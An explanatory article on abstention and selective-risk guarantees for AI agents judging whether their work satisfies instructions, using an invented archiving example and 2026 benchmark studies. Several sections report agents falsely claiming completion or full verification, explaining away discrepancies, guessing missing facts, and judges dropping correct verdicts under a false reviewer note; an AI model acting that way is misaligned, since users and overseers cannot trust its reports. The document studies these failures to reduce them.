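# Abstention guarantees for AI agents that judge whether an outcome satisfies their instructions

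## What it means to abstain on a judgment of success

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps and decides for itself when the task is done. To make that decision, it classifies the outcome as either satisfying the instructions or not. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer. Selective prediction is the area of machine learning that studies classifiers that can also abstain from answering, and some of its methods come with proofs about how often the remaining answers are wrong.

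Suppose a user tells an agent to archive the finished projects on a shared drive. The agent moves some folders and must then judge whether the result is what the user wanted. A project with open tasks and a deadline next month should have stayed where it was, and one that the client signed off last year belongs in the archive. But another project has every task closed and no client sign-off. If the agent archived that one, did it do what the user asked?

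A goal judgment is an answer to the question of whether an outcome satisfies an agent's instructions. The judge is the classifier or model that gives this answer, and it may be part of the agent or separate from it. A judge abstains when it gives no verdict, and defers when it abstains and the case then goes to a person. Abstaining withholds only the verdict, so a folder the agent was handling is still either in the archive or outside it, and somebody has to decide what happens to it in the meantime.

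### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective classifier, one that can abstain, as a pair of functions (f, g). The function f gives a verdict on any outcome x. The judge reports that verdict if g(x) is 1 and abstains if g(x) is 0. If g(x) is between 0 and 1, it is the probability that the judge reports the verdict. In practice, g often just compares a confidence score with a threshold.

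Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Write X for an outcome drawn from the cases the judge meets, Y for the correct verdict on it, and ℓ for a loss that is 1 when the verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}\,g(X), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left(\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)\right)}{\mathbb{E}\,g(X)}.$$

Coverage is the share of cases on which the judge gives a verdict, and selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If g is 1 everywhere, the judge never abstains, so coverage is 100% and selective risk is the ordinary error rate, here called the base risk. These quantities have to be estimated from a sample of cases with human verdicts, because nobody has the full distribution of cases.

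In an example with invented numbers, a judge evaluates 1,000 past outcomes of requests like the archiving one, each with a human verdict. When it must decide all of them, it gets 120 wrong, so its base risk is 12%. When it decides only the 600 it is most confident about, it gets 6 wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 1%. The other 400 go to a person, who has to review between three and four outcomes for each of the 114 mistakes the judge would have made on them.

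Each threshold gives one such pair of numbers, and plotting them all gives the risk-coverage curve. Its shape depends on how well g separates the judge's errors from its correct verdicts. If g picked 600 outcomes at random, about 72 of the verdicts would be wrong and the risk would stay at 12%. If g ranked the outcomes perfectly, all 120 errors would come last and the judge could decide 880 outcomes without a mistake. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measures selective classifiers by their distance from this perfect ranking, and points out that rescaling the confidence scores can't close the gap if their order stays the same.

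Real judges separate reliable verdicts from unreliable ones less cleanly than the invented judge does. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, a panel of automated judges voted on 75 recorded runs, and a human annotator who had not seen the votes labelled the same runs. The panel and the human agreed on 90.7% of them. If the panel had abstained on the 14 runs where it split two to one, its coverage would have been 81%, and its disagreement with the human would have dropped from 9.3% to 6.6%. The improvement is small because the panel was unanimous on four of the seven runs where it disagreed with the human. With so few runs, one more or one fewer disagreement would change these figures noticeably.

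### Two kinds of borderline case

A judge might be unsure about the project with no sign-off because people at the firm disagree about when a project is finished. The project manager calls it finished when the work is finished, the account manager waits for the client's signature, and the firm has never had to choose. In a contested case like this one, the two would reach different verdicts even if they had every document they asked for.

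Suppose everyone at the firm would agree that a project isn't finished until the client signs, but the agent has no way to know this. It has twenty examples of correctly archived projects, and in all twenty the tasks were closed and the client had signed. The examples fit both "finished means all tasks closed" and "finished means signed off". These two readings give different verdicts on a project whose tasks are all closed but whose client hasn't signed. Such a project is an underdetermined case, because people would agree on the verdict but the examples don't settle it.

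Philosophers of vagueness make a closely related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls a case a relative borderline case when the question has an answer but the means of finding it are inadequate. For example, people may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy counts as obese, but they could calculate his body mass index. In an absolute borderline case, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, the question itself is incomplete, so no inquiry can settle it. A speaker who announces a cut-off is in effect answering a different question. Instructions differ from ordinary words because they have an author. The user can set a rule for whether an unsigned project on her own drive counts as "finished", even though she can't discover what the word really means in that case, and the case is easy from then on.

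The standard example of an underdetermined case is a story, probably untrue, about a tank classifier. In the story, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and researchers found that it had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunny weather and all the American ones in cloudy weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of contradictory versions, concludes that the story likely began with a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s. The story is still a useful illustration because the photographs in it fit two concepts equally well, and any human could have said which one the army meant.

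This is awkward for a designer because the same folder can be either kind of case, depending on whether the firm's staff would disagree about it or all give the same answer. The judge can't tell which from the folder's contents. The distinction matters because the user can settle an underdetermined case with a single answer, whereas in a contested case the account manager would contradict the project manager's answer.

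Studies that collect human verdicts on agents give a rough idea of how often success is open to dispute. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students reviewed recorded runs of agents operating phones, with two to four students per run, and marked each run a success or a failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators judged whether computer-using agents had fully completed their tasks. They agreed 98.6% of the time for one agent, 97.7% for another, and 89.2% for a third. These annotators worked from a list of items to mark pass or fail, which settles some disputes in advance.

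Some of this disagreement must come from slips, such as a missed screenshot, rather than contested cases, and the students in the phone study did agree on a final label after discussing their differences. But if two people differ on 11.6% of runs, a judge that copies one of them perfectly has a measured risk of 11.6% against the other. A selective risk of 1% therefore makes sense only relative to a particular person's verdicts, which in the archiving example are the user's.

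Machine learning has other ways of classifying doubt, but none exactly matches this one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model can't recover the right answer in some region (for example, because similar cases have different labels), from novelty rejection, where a case is too unlike the training examples. Contested cases fall under ambiguity, while underdetermined ones look more like novelty. But the unsigned project isn't obviously unusual. The agent has seen many closed tasks and, presumably, many unsigned projects that were still under way. Only the combination is new, so a detector that looks for unusual folders could easily miss it.

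The other common division is between epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down for agents that can talk to their users, because the uncertainty in a vague request looks irreducible until the agent asks a question. They also show that standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. If a learner has only two models left, one certain of yes and the other certain of no, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between the surviving models, but close to zero when defined by how many survive. The agent with two readings of "finished" is in the same position, and its decision whether to abstain should depend on the disagreement.

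A single confidence score hides these distinctions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had language models report two numbers at each step, one for confidence in the next action and one for doubt about whether the user had fully specified the goal. The models asked the user a question only when the second number was high. On household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, this raised the F1 score for asking (a combined measure of asking when needed and not otherwise) by 73% over a single confidence number, averaged across five models. But both numbers are the model's own reports, with no proof that they are accurate, and doubt about the goal would presumably be high in both contested and underdetermined cases.

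### The problem as alignment researchers posed it

AI alignment researchers came to the subject through the underdetermined case. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagined a machine that learns what to value from labelled examples, classifying outcomes as an image recogniser classifies images. Suppose its examples rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, but include no mechanical figures that mimic happiness. The simplest rule that fits the examples might give the highest rating to a world full of such figures. Soares wanted the learner to notice when its examples give no information about some dimension, and to ask its operators about it. But he recognised that the system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers had lost interest.

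In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues put this problem first in a list of eight and called it "inductive ambiguity identification". The task is to build systems that detect when the training data leave a classification badly underdetermined and query the user only when necessary. They had a strict guarantee in mind: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They wanted this because one small mistake in a safety-critical system can have catastrophic consequences. The word "significant" leaves room for minor mistakes, such as misfiling a folder that the user can move back.

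Statisticians had already developed classifiers that can decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow in 1957, whose rule is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. But Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and in the tank story the network's probabilities are wrong. A network that had learned to classify tanks by brightness could label a Soviet tank under cloud as American with high confidence, so a threshold on that confidence would not make it abstain.

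Taylor and colleagues also looked at conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels instead of one. Under its assumptions, the set contains the true label about, say, 95% of the time, and an ambiguous case tends to get a set with several labels. For a judge with two possible verdicts, a set containing both amounts to abstaining. Taylor and colleagues objected that the method assumes the cases are exchangeable, which means roughly that future cases resemble past ones and their order carries no information. They also objected that 95% is not enough where even a single error could be highly undesirable.

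The running example shows that the second objection is stronger than it looks. Suppose the sets miss the true verdict on exactly 5% of the 1,000 outcomes, or 50 outcomes. Suppose also that 400 outcomes get both verdicts and no set is empty. A set containing both verdicts can't miss, so all 50 misses fall among the 600 outcomes that get a single verdict, and the judge's selective risk is 8.3%. Still, a designer can raise the 95% level if more abstentions are acceptable. No level can correct for a false assumption about future cases, so the first objection seems more serious.

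### What a guarantee can promise

A "guarantee" can mean several things here. The strictest is a promise that the judge makes no errors. A judge that always abstains meets it trivially, so the guarantee is useful only if the judge still decides enough cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener call error-free judgment of the cases decided "perfect learning", and they show that it is sometimes possible with useful coverage if the judge decides only when every interpretation that fits the examples gives the same verdict. They assume that the correct interpretation is among those under consideration and that it fixes the verdict on every case. Contested cases violate the second assumption. If the project manager and the account manager both label examples, there may be no interpretation that fits them all. The promise of no errors is therefore suited to underdetermined cases.

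A bound on the error rate is a weaker guarantee that allows some disagreement. The designer chooses a target risk and a small failure probability δ, and the method sets g so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is no higher than the target. The δ is needed because a sample may contain unusually few errors. A judge that made six errors in 600 verdicts might make twelve in the next 600. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a judge with a true selective risk of 1% could be wrong about every unsigned project it decides, provided such projects make up no more than 1% of its verdicts. That average is over cases like those in the sample, so the objection about future cases applies here too.

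The remaining guarantee limits how many times the judge may abstain in total. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is based on this idea, and Taylor and colleagues saw it as a precedent for the guarantee they wanted. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes it with a hundred experts, one of whom is good. The learner answers when the experts who have done well so far nearly agree. Otherwise it abstains, learns the right answer, and lowers its trust in the experts who were wrong, which can happen only a limited number of times. The cases may arrive in any order and need not resemble earlier ones. But like perfect learning, the scheme depends on having a good expert in the pool. Taylor and colleagues also note that efficient methods exist only for simple classes of hypotheses.

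A limit on the number of questions doesn't make them good questions. Suppose all twenty of the agent's examples closed on a weekday. The rule "finished means closed on a weekday" also fits them, so the agent will ask the user about a project that closed on a Sunday. That question counts toward the limit as much as the one about the client's signature.

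## How often current agents misjudge whether they are done

Before deciding when a judge should abstain, a designer needs to know how often it is wrong when it always answers. To measure this, the designer collects finished episodes, each one attempt at one task, and records the judge's verdict on each. The designer also gets a second verdict that doesn't depend on the judge's, either from a person who inspects the outcome or from a program that checks the final state, for example by listing which folders are in the archive. The base risk is the share of episodes on which the two verdicts differ.

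That total includes both false acceptances, where the agent judges the task done although the outcome doesn't satisfy the instructions, and false rejections, where it judges the task not done although the outcome does. On the shared drive, a false acceptance leaves a live project in the archive with nobody looking for it, while a false rejection leads the agent to redo work that was fine or bother the user about it.

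Studies can also report false acceptances as a percentage of all failures or of all acceptances. Suppose the invented judge from the archiving example made 90 false acceptances and 30 false rejections among its 1,000 verdicts, and that 200 of the outcomes were failures. It accepted 45% of the failures, but because it accepted 860 outcomes in all, only 10.5% of its acceptances were wrong. A user who has just read a "done" verdict cares about the second figure, which depends heavily on how often the agent fails.

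### Agents that judge their own work

In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, operated simulated robot arms. The 30 tasks included building a house of blocks from a picture and finding a fake coin with a balance. An episode ended only when the agent declared completion, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A scoring program then determined success from the recorded positions of the objects. Each agent attempted every task several times through each of 13 control interfaces. The analysis of completion claims uses one attempt for each combination of task and interface, or 390 episodes per agent.

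Claude Code declared completion in 82.1% of the episodes it had failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Of all their completion claims, 26.0% and 21.8% were false. These percentages correspond to 96 and 78 false acceptances, so if an episode without a claim counts as a verdict of "not done", the base risk was 24.6% for Claude Code and 20.0% for Codex. The figures also imply that both agents claimed completion every time they had succeeded, so they made no false rejections. Declaring every episode complete would have given base risks of 30.0% and 28.2%, so the agents' own judgment reduced the risk by only about five percentage points for Claude Code and about eight for Codex.

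Designers should keep the raw counts because an agent can make fewer false claims of completion while missing a larger share of its failures. In one of the experiments, Claude Code failed 38 of 90 episodes when it could issue only one action at a time, and it claimed completion in 27 of those failures. When it could write short programs that checked the scene as they ran, it failed 22 and claimed completion in 19. The share of failures it accepted as complete rose from 71.1% to 86.4%, presumably because the remaining failures were harder to notice.

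The agents often already had images showing that their claims of completion were false. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the instruction and the last camera images that the agent had received before it declared completion. The model recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and confirmed 95.4% of its true ones. For Codex, the figures were 80.9% and 98.7%. In one episode, Codex was told to put a white knight on the black king's square. It reported that it had done so, though the knight was lying on its side. The same model, judging from the images in a fresh context, reported that the knight was near the edge of the board. The agents had made most of these false claims without looking at the scene again.

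A designer could use this as an abstention rule by having the agent withhold its claim whenever the fresh judge disagrees. If false claims were as common in the images the judge saw as in the whole experiment, Codex would keep about 81% of its claims, and the share that are false would fall from 21.8% to about 5%. Claude Code would keep about 78%, and its false share would fall from 26.0% to about 10%. These estimates are probably optimistic because they cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out one task that neither agent solved and six whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. On those six, the judge rejected many true completions.

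Automatically checking whether each grasp or placement had worked helped much less. The share of failed episodes ending in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, a difference of one episode in 16. These checks can all pass even when the agent has built the wrong house.

The robot agents usually had the evidence in front of them, but agents working at a command line may not, because they often have to write the test they rely on. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses, the software that gives a language model its tools and controls when a run ends. They read all 45 runs that the model Kimi K3 failed in one harness on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks. Thirty-five of the runs ended with a final report, and in every report the agent said it had verified every requirement.

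In three of the 35 runs, the agent saw a discrepancy but explained it away as a defect in its own test code, a problem it had already fixed, or the behaviour of the original software. The benchmark's grader later failed the work on that same item in all three. A rule that made the agent abstain after any unresolved discrepancy would have caught only these three runs.

One task in the study asked for a game console chip whose simulated video output matched a reference image pixel by pixel. The agent's repairs removed most of the mismatch. It then compared frame 40 of its chip's output with frame 60 of its own model of the console, found no differences, and took this as proof of an exact match. The harness prompted it to re-check all the requirements before finishing. The agent spent seven more turns using the same comparison and again reported an exact match, but the grader found 123 of 61,440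 pixels wrong. Asking an agent whether it is sure adds little if it answers by rerunning the same faulty test. A confidence score that rises with each passed check would also have risen in this case.

### Outcomes that look right and aren't

So far, "done" has meant that the world ended up in the right state, but instructions often ask for more. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of errands across simulated services such as email and calendars, gives the example of a user who asks her assistant to answer her husband's email and propose a new time for dinner. The assistant also has a standing instruction to text him afterwards so that he checks his email. An agent that sends a perfect email but doesn't text him hasn't done what she asked.

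The benchmark therefore checks three things separately. A program and a language model examine the changes to the services' data. A second language model compares the agent's final message with a reference answer. A third, which also has access to the record of the run, checks whether the agent followed instructions about how to work. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every check that applies. In the two groups of tasks with instructions about how to work, 30.6% of failed attempts failed only the third check.

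The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because annotators added instructions they expected models to break. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact share. If the user at the firm had told the agent to ask the account manager before moving anything, the archive would look the same whether or not the agent had asked. A judge that checks only the folders would have no reason to abstain, because nothing in them is borderline.

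Yang and colleagues also built 100 tasks that lacked a fact only the user knew, such as the new time for dinner. The agents were instructed in the prompt to search the services and ask the user for anything missing. Across twelve models and five harnesses, 29.5% of attempts at these tasks ended without any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied at least once. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%.

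These cases are underdetermined, and the agent could have noticed the gap when its search found nothing. Some agents kept searching instead. On one task, GPT 5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in one harness looking for information that only the user had, while in a simpler harness it asked the user and got the answer. Agents that did contact the user didn't always ask for what they needed. Claude Fable 5 asked for the missing fact in 22 of the 30 first messages that the researchers read, and in some of the other eight it reported completion based on a guess.

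### Separate judges and their opposite error

A separate judge can avoid some of these mistakes because it has no part in the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, the Universal Verifier, for agents that operate websites. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't fit them to the agent's behaviour. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run and uses them to score the agent's work. It then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

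On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the verifier accepted 1% of the failures and rejected 32% of the successes. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. Two older verifiers with their original models accepted between 22% and 60% of the failures. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58 between the verifier and the outside annotators' labels and between 0.53 and 0.57 among the annotators themselves. So the verifier agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, although they don't agree especially well on these runs.

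| Judge | Episodes | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Base risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code on its own work (Bai and colleagues) | 390 | 82.1% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Codex on its own work (Bai and colleagues) | 390 | 70.9% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Universal Verifier, in-house labels (Rosset and colleagues) | 140 | 1% | 32% | 19% |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels (Rosset and colleagues) | 106 | 8% | 31% | 12% |

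The tasks differ too much for the table to rank these judges. But Codex and the verifier on the in-house runs make nearly opposite errors, even though their base risk is almost the same. A single confidence threshold would treat them alike. A designer who worries mainly about false acceptances would instead want Codex to abstain on some of its "done" verdicts, but could accept the verifier's as they are.

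Even with an 8% false-acceptance rate, many of a verifier's "done" verdicts can be wrong if most runs fail. Most of the 106 runs with outside labels were failures, so 8% of the failures is a large number compared with the few successes. The published scores imply that around four in ten of the verifier's "done" verdicts on those runs were wrong, though this estimate is rough because it rests on perhaps 18 acceptances. On the in-house runs, where successes were much more common, almost none were wrong. A designer who measures a judge on a capable agent and then uses it on a weak one should expect a larger share of its acceptances to be wrong.

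Rosset and colleagues' method gives a verdict even on under-specified tasks. It asks whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and assumes that such a user cares mostly about the primary intent. Rounding a price of $5.95 to $6 counts as a success, and so does booking a table through a different website, unless the user insisted on the first one. A shopping basket with an unrequested warranty in it does not count as a success. These conventions are sensible, but they settle contested cases by stipulation. A judge applying the method to the unsigned project would have to decide whether a reasonable user is more like the project manager or the account manager, instead of abstaining.

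Judges still make errors when they have tools to inspect the result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as judges that could run code, query databases or search the web. Each judged roughly 980 finished runs whose success had been determined independently. The judges were right 70.5% to 76.3% of the time, a base risk of 23.7% to 29.5%, though stronger models have appeared since.

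The researchers then added a false note to the prompt that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the four, abandoned 287 of its 747 correct verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 78 of 731. Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" overturned 8% of correct verdicts across all the judges. On four of the five datasets, a false note of failure did more damage than a false note of success.

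In most of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database and recognised that this contradicted the expert, but still failed the run. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a mistaken verdict, from 30% to 12%.

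This matters for any judge that reads the agent's own report, because that report is usually a confident statement of success. In the experiment, false notes of success from a supposed reviewer overturned between 5% and 36% of correct rejections, depending on the dataset. The experiment didn't use agents' own reports, so it doesn't measure their effect directly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes a checking program for each task, guards against the same danger by giving the final state precedence over the agent's messages when both bear on a requirement. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

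### Errors in the reference verdicts

The numbers above are reliable only if the verdicts used to check the judge are correct, and benchmark tests often give wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew a 500-task "verified" set from the tasks that passed the screening. A year later, another audit found 26 tasks in that set whose tests still accepted wrong patches.

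If a judge correctly rejects one of those wrong patches, its answer is scored as a false rejection under the official verdict. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that official tests more often accept wrong work, while automatically written ones mainly reject correct work. Their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions there. A designer who replaces one kind of test with the other may therefore see the measured errors of an unchanged judge shift between false rejections and false acceptances.

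Human verdicts can also be unreliable. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, outside annotators judged each run without seeing the verifier's reasoning, then could revise their verdicts after reading it. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers think the annotators had missed these failures at first, which is plausible for long runs full of screenshots. But some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, as the machine judges did, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It seems safer to collect the reference verdict before anyone sees the judge's answer, and to have a third person review disagreements.

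Different rules for success also produce different labels. Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 web runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successes, and judged eight of them failures. Some of those eight may be labeling mistakes, and others may be debatable. Either way, a designer who wants a selective risk of 1% needs labels with an error rate far below 1%, or the measured risk will mostly reflect errors in the labels.

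### Whether confidence tracks the errors

Counting errors gives the base risk. To learn whether abstaining would lower it, the designer must also record a score with each verdict and check whether wrong verdicts tend to score lower than right ones. A bare completion claim can't serve as that score. In all 35 of its failed final reports, Kimi K3 claimed that it had verified everything, so the claim can't help identify the failures.

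The worked examples in the study by Brown and colleagues include the judges' stated confidence. In the database case, the judge was 99% confident in its correct verdict without the false note. With the note, it was 70% confident in its wrong verdict, so a threshold of 80% would have made it abstain. In a file-sorting task, the judge was 82% confident in its wrong verdict, which would have passed that threshold. In a task about museum instruments, the judge was 82% confident when it was right and 92% confident when it was wrong, so raising the threshold to 90% would have discarded the correct verdict and kept the wrong one.

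The researchers chose these examples to illustrate how judges fail under a misleading note, so they can't be used to estimate how well confidence works in general, but they show that confidence scores can be in the wrong order.

Disagreement between repeated runs of the judge is another signal for abstaining. The museum task was borderline because the agent called an instrument a huqin, while the museum's title for it was erhu, a type of huqin. Without the false note in the prompt, the judge accepted the answer in two of three runs, so a rule to abstain on any split vote would have sent the case to a person. With the note, all three runs rejected the answer, so the rule would have kept the wrong verdict.

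## Choosing an error target and counting its cost

A designer who knows a judge's base risk still has to decide how many errors to accept and how many abstentions to allow in order to avoid the rest.

### Three ways to state the target

Chow's rule starts from a price for abstaining. Let a wrong verdict cost 1, a right verdict 0 and an abstention c. Let r(x) be the conditional risk of an outcome x, meaning the probability that the judge's verdict on it is wrong. Then

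$$\text{expected cost of deciding} = r(x), \qquad \text{cost of abstaining} = c,$$

so the judge should decide when r(x) < c and abstain when r(x) > c. If the user needs two minutes to review an outcome and forty to repair the damage from a wrong verdict, c is 2/40, or 5%.

Often nobody can say how much worse a wrong verdict is than an abstention, because a wrong verdict may lose a client while an abstention takes minutes of someone's time. The designer can then set a target selective risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it. If staff have time to review only 200 of every 1,000 outcomes, the designer can instead require 80% coverage and look for the lowest selective risk.

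*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that one family of rules solves all three problems. The judge picks the verdict with the lower expected loss, reports it if that loss (the conditional risk) is below a threshold, and abstains if it is above. Only the threshold differs between the problems. When the risk is exactly at the threshold, the judge may have to choose at random between reporting and abstaining.

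Suppose the invented archiving judge has a conditional risk of 1% on 600 of its 1,000 outcomes, 8% on another 100, and about 35% on the remaining 300. It would then make about 120 expected errors, which matches its base risk of 12%. If it abstains whenever the conditional risk exceeds 5%, it decides only the 600. With a target risk of 2%, it also decides the next 100, because 6 errors plus 8 errors in 700 verdicts average exactly 2%. Those extra 100 verdicts save the user 200 minutes of review but cause 8 errors, which take 320 minutes to repair. A user with these review and repair times would want a stricter target, so it's worth working out what risk cutoff a target implies before adopting it.

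The proof assumes the designer knows the true probabilities, but in practice they have to be estimated from data. A threshold derived from an error target also depends on the mix of cases. If the drive held fewer safe projects, a person would have to judge the hundred risky ones, whereas an abstention penalty of 5% would give the same threshold as before.

### The abstention floor

Some targets are expensive for any judge. Let μ be the base risk, α a target risk below it, and a the share of cases on which the judge abstains. The cases it decides can contribute at most α(1 − a) errors. The cases it abstains on can account for at most a, which happens if the judge would have been wrong on every one of them. Together they must account for all the errors, so

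$$\mu \le \alpha(1-a) + a, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proposes checking this floor before choosing a method. The algebra is elementary, and Kotte traces the rule that reaches the floor to Chow and later work on selective classification. The floor is useful because it can be lowered only by reducing the base risk or loosening the target, not by improving the confidence score, enlarging the calibration set or tightening the proof.

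For the archiving judge, with a 12% base risk and a 2% target, the floor is 0.10/0.98, or about 10.2%, so the judge must abstain on at least 103 of the 1,000 outcomes. If all 103 would have been errors, 17 errors remain among 897 verdicts, which just meets the target.

But the judge described above abstains on 300 outcomes to meet the same target, and it would have been right on about 194 of them and wrong on about 106. The floor is much lower because it is calculated as if every abstention removed an error, while a judge with a 35% chance of being wrong has to abstain about three times to remove one. Tightening the target to 1% raises the floor only from 10.2% to 11.1%, but raises this judge's abstentions from 30% to 40%. A designer can use the floor to rule out a target, but not to predict how often a judge will abstain to meet it.

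The floor can be high for current agents. Codex had a base risk of 20.0% when it judged its own robot tasks, so a 2% target would require it to abstain on at least 18.4% of them. Kotte gives similar figures for language models that extract names from text. With a 10% target, a 72-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%.

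### What keeps a judge above the floor

When each verdict is either right or wrong, Kotte attributes all abstention beyond the floor to ordering, meaning that the judge's score doesn't rank its errors last. Some of this misordering is unavoidable, and a designer needs to know how much.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, bound the gap in accuracy between a judge and one with a perfect ranking by a sum:

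$$\text{gap} \le \text{ambiguity} + \text{model error} + \text{ranking error} + \text{sampling noise} + \text{residual}.$$

Ambiguity is the error rate that even the best possible verdicts would have on the cases the judge decides. If the people who label unsigned projects split evenly, no judge can be right about more than half of them, and the judge must abstain on two to remove one error. Model error is the accuracy the judge loses compared with those best verdicts, for example by overlooking a sign-off that is in the folder. Ranking error is the accuracy it loses by choosing the wrong cases to decide. This is the difference between its accuracy on the cases its score selected and its accuracy on an equal number of cases that it is most likely to get right. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, and the residual covers imperfect training and distribution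 shift.

The paper's formula for model error needs a correction. As printed, it compares the judge's chance of being right with the probability of a positive label. These are equal whenever the judge gives a positive verdict, so a judge that accepted everything would have no model error. The definition above, accuracy lost relative to the best possible verdicts, avoids this problem.

The terms can overlap, since a stronger model may make fewer errors and rank them better, but they need different remedies. Clearer instructions reduce ambiguity, and more evidence or a more capable model reduces model error. Reducing ranking error requires a better score, and one popular remedy does little to reduce it.

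That remedy is calibration, which adjusts confidence scores so that, for instance, verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A judge that reported 88% confidence in every archiving verdict would be perfectly calibrated, but its score would be useless for choosing when to abstain. Most calibration methods rescale the scores without changing their ranking. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three kinds of neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, made the confidence figures more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking of the predictions. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when there are 100 classes, but not when there are only two possible verdicts.

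A designer can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict the judge's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the judge's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained such a selector on 8,000 answers to trivia questions from the language model Qwen3-14B. At required confidence levels of 65% and 85%, average coverage was 30.9% with the selector, compared with 20.2% using Qwen3-14B's own calibrated confidence, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On another set of questions, the selector still beat the calibrated confidence without being refitted, but abstaining on everything would have scored better than either.

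A designer who has decided how bad an abstention is relative to an error needs calibrated scores. If an abstention is 5% as bad as an error, Chow's rule tells the agent to abstain when its estimated risk of error is above 5%, which works only if judgments with an estimated risk of 5% are wrong 5% of the time. A designer who has a target risk instead can find the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases. This method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated.

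### Different targets for the two errors

So far every wrong verdict has had the same cost, but a false acceptance is often worse than a false rejection. The result of Franc and colleagues allows for this. Let a false acceptance cost A and a false rejection B, and let p be the probability that the outcome satisfies the instructions. Accepting then has an expected cost of A(1 − p) and rejecting has one of Bp. Comparing each with the price of abstaining gives

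$$\text{accept if } p > 1-\frac{c}{A}, \qquad \text{reject if } p < \frac{c}{B}, \qquad \text{abstain in between.}$$

If a false acceptance costs 50 minutes, a false rejection 5 and a review 2, the judge should accept above 96% and reject below 40%. It needs to be 96% sure to accept an outcome but only 60% sure to reject one. (If reviews cost more than about 4.5 minutes here, the two regions would meet and the judge would never abstain.)

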